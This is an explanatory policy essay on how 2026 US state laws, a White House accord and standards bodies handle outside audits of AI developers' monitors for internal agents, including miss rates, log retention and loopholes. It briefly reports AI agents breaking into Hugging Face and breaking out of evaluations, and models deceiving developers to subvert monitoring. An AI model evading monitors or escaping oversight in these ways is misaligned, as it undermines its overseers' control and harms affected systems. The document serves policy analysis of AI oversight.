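From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An outside auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that contains these rules.

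The audit can therefore only be as demanding as the framework. Suppose one developer writes that it "monitors internal agents and reviews alerts", and another promises to keep its monitor's miss rate below 20% on new test cases every quarter. The first could pass with a monitor that misses 81% of harmful actions, while the second could fail with one that misses 25%. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and a thorough auditor might test the monitor as part of that. But when the law discusses these controls, it mentions senior staff and their authority, not error rates.

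The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove material, or restrict note-taking. If the auditor can't copy the monitor's verdicts, the developer would need to publish a fingerprint of them before the auditor names a sample of sessions.

The law also sets no retention period for agent logs. If a developer deletes them after 30 days, an auditor who visits once a year can sample logs from only about 8% of it. A developer could comply with the letter of the law and still leave its auditor with no logs from the month of an incident.

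The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal as far as secrecy allows. Unlike METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the section doesn't give the auditor a right to comment on the redactions.

SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer whose monitor misses an incident may never have to report it. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under a rule like this, the 72 hours would have started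 only then, assuming the intrusion was serious enough to count.

Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wilson Sonsini. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the bad publicity from a failed audit may matter more than the fine.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like Illinois's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's existing law on frontier models requires an outside audit. Officials in New York and California may therefore learn how a developer says it monitors its agents, but they have no independent measurement to check that account against.

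California enacted two more laws in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the first, under which a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to act, and working groups will help identify standards. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

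Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators removed this protection. That seems wise while nobody knows how to certify a model well, since a lenient certifier could have sold protection from lawsuits. But developers now have less to gain from an assessment unless their customers ask for one.

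The second law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. These auditors must register from 2029. In their reports, they must list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, along with any material gaps in the evidence or access they had (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who never saw the agents' logs would have to say so, although the law requires the report to go only to the audited company.

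California's AB 1405 is also stricter than Illinois's SB 315 about auditor independence. SB 315 bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. AB 1405 also bars business and employment relationships that could reasonably impair an auditor's judgement, and forbids auditors from evaluating their own work. A consultancy that runs a joint business group with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, would probably have more trouble auditing that developer under AB 1405.

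DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of a similar idea. Neither the draft nor the study creates an audit duty yet.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point AI accord on 29 September 2026. It asks each company to have internal controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. It also asks for an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check those controls separately, and for a board committee to oversee both checks. The outside reviewer assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted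 in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

This comes closer to addressing monitors than any of the state laws does, but "as intended" is vague. A company that accepted a 30% miss rate when it designed its monitor could say that the monitor works as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore both approve a monitor after very different amounts of work.

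Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules only if the standard matches those rules on incident reporting, risk assessment and outside audits. The accord doesn't require incident reporting, so it probably won't qualify.

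On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration that they would hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the later date. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. That could be useful if they help write demanding standards, but auditors who help design a company's controls would later be judging their own work.

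The federal position may change again soon. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a government task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February.

### Standards and certificates

An auditor needs criteria for judging a monitor. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 directs auditors to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Few such standards or practices exist for AI monitors.

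The main published standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Its controls include event logs and monitoring during operation. Companies can get a certificate from an accredited auditor, which shows that they have a working process for managing AI but not how many harmful actions their monitors miss.

A standard on logging would help more. ISO circulated a draft of one, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025, and European standards bodies have been drafting another on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the AI Act. Draft requirements can change, so a firm shouldn't claim to comply with a standard because it meets an early version.

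NIST's AI 800-4 isn't a standard either. In it, Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. NIST had started an initiative on standards for AI agents a month before publishing AI 800-4. One of the initiative's early documents, a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions, includes the right question for this purpose, which is how to log agents' actions so that others can verify them, but it sets no requirements.

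Private certification has moved faster. AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents from a company that also works on insuring them, combines an audit of controls with repeated outside testing. The tests cover what the agent does, such as whether it resists attacks or makes unsafe tool calls. They can tell a buyer a lot, but an agent that resists nearly every attack, as the Claude models tested by Trajectory Labs did, can pass even if its monitor contributes nothing. A buyer who wants to rely on the monitor should ask for its error rates separately.

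### Whether the law should require testing

Supporters of mandatory testing can point out that in voluntary checks, the operator decides whom to invite and what they may examine. METR has admitted that wanting further invitations affected some of its drafting decisions. Companies with the worst monitors also have the least reason to invite anyone. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law as part of a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. The 2026 incidents support the argument for mandatory testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored their products but not the evaluations in which their agents broke out.

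The main objection to setting a numerical legal standard for monitors is that nobody yet knows how to measure them well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules rely on prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. In the EU, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards behind them weren't ready.

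A pass mark shows the difficulty. Suppose a law allowed a miss rate of at most 20%, measured on 52 cases. A monitor that really misses 25% would have 10 or fewer misses, and so pass, about 21% of the time. If a developer could enter five equally poor monitors, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passed would be

1 − 0.79⁵ ≈ 70%.

If a law required a fixed test, developers could tune their monitors to its cases. A test that covered only one kind of harm could also make monitors worse at detecting others, as happened when Yang and colleagues trained a monitor on insecure code alone.

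These are good arguments against a pass mark and a fixed test, but they are much weaker against outside testing. An auditor can write several hundred new cases each year and count every attempt the developer makes. Outsiders can also keep their cases from the builders, as Apollo did with its held-out attacks on auto mode. Such testing costs more than reusing a public benchmark, and there may be too few qualified auditors at first, which is a reason to start with the largest developers.

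The objection also applies mostly to the miss rate. Auditors can already check coverage and response times, so a law could require both checks now, along with a minimum period for keeping agent logs. It could also require an outsider to test error rates and report the results, the number of test cases and who wrote them, without setting a maximum error rate. The regulator could see the results for each type of harm, and the public only the totals, so that attackers don't learn where the monitor is weakest.

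A legal limit on the miss rate would make sense once different testers get similar results for the same monitor on the same kind of work. One test of auto mode found a miss rate of 17% and another found 81%, so a limit between those figures would mostly have led developers to choose the test with the lower result.
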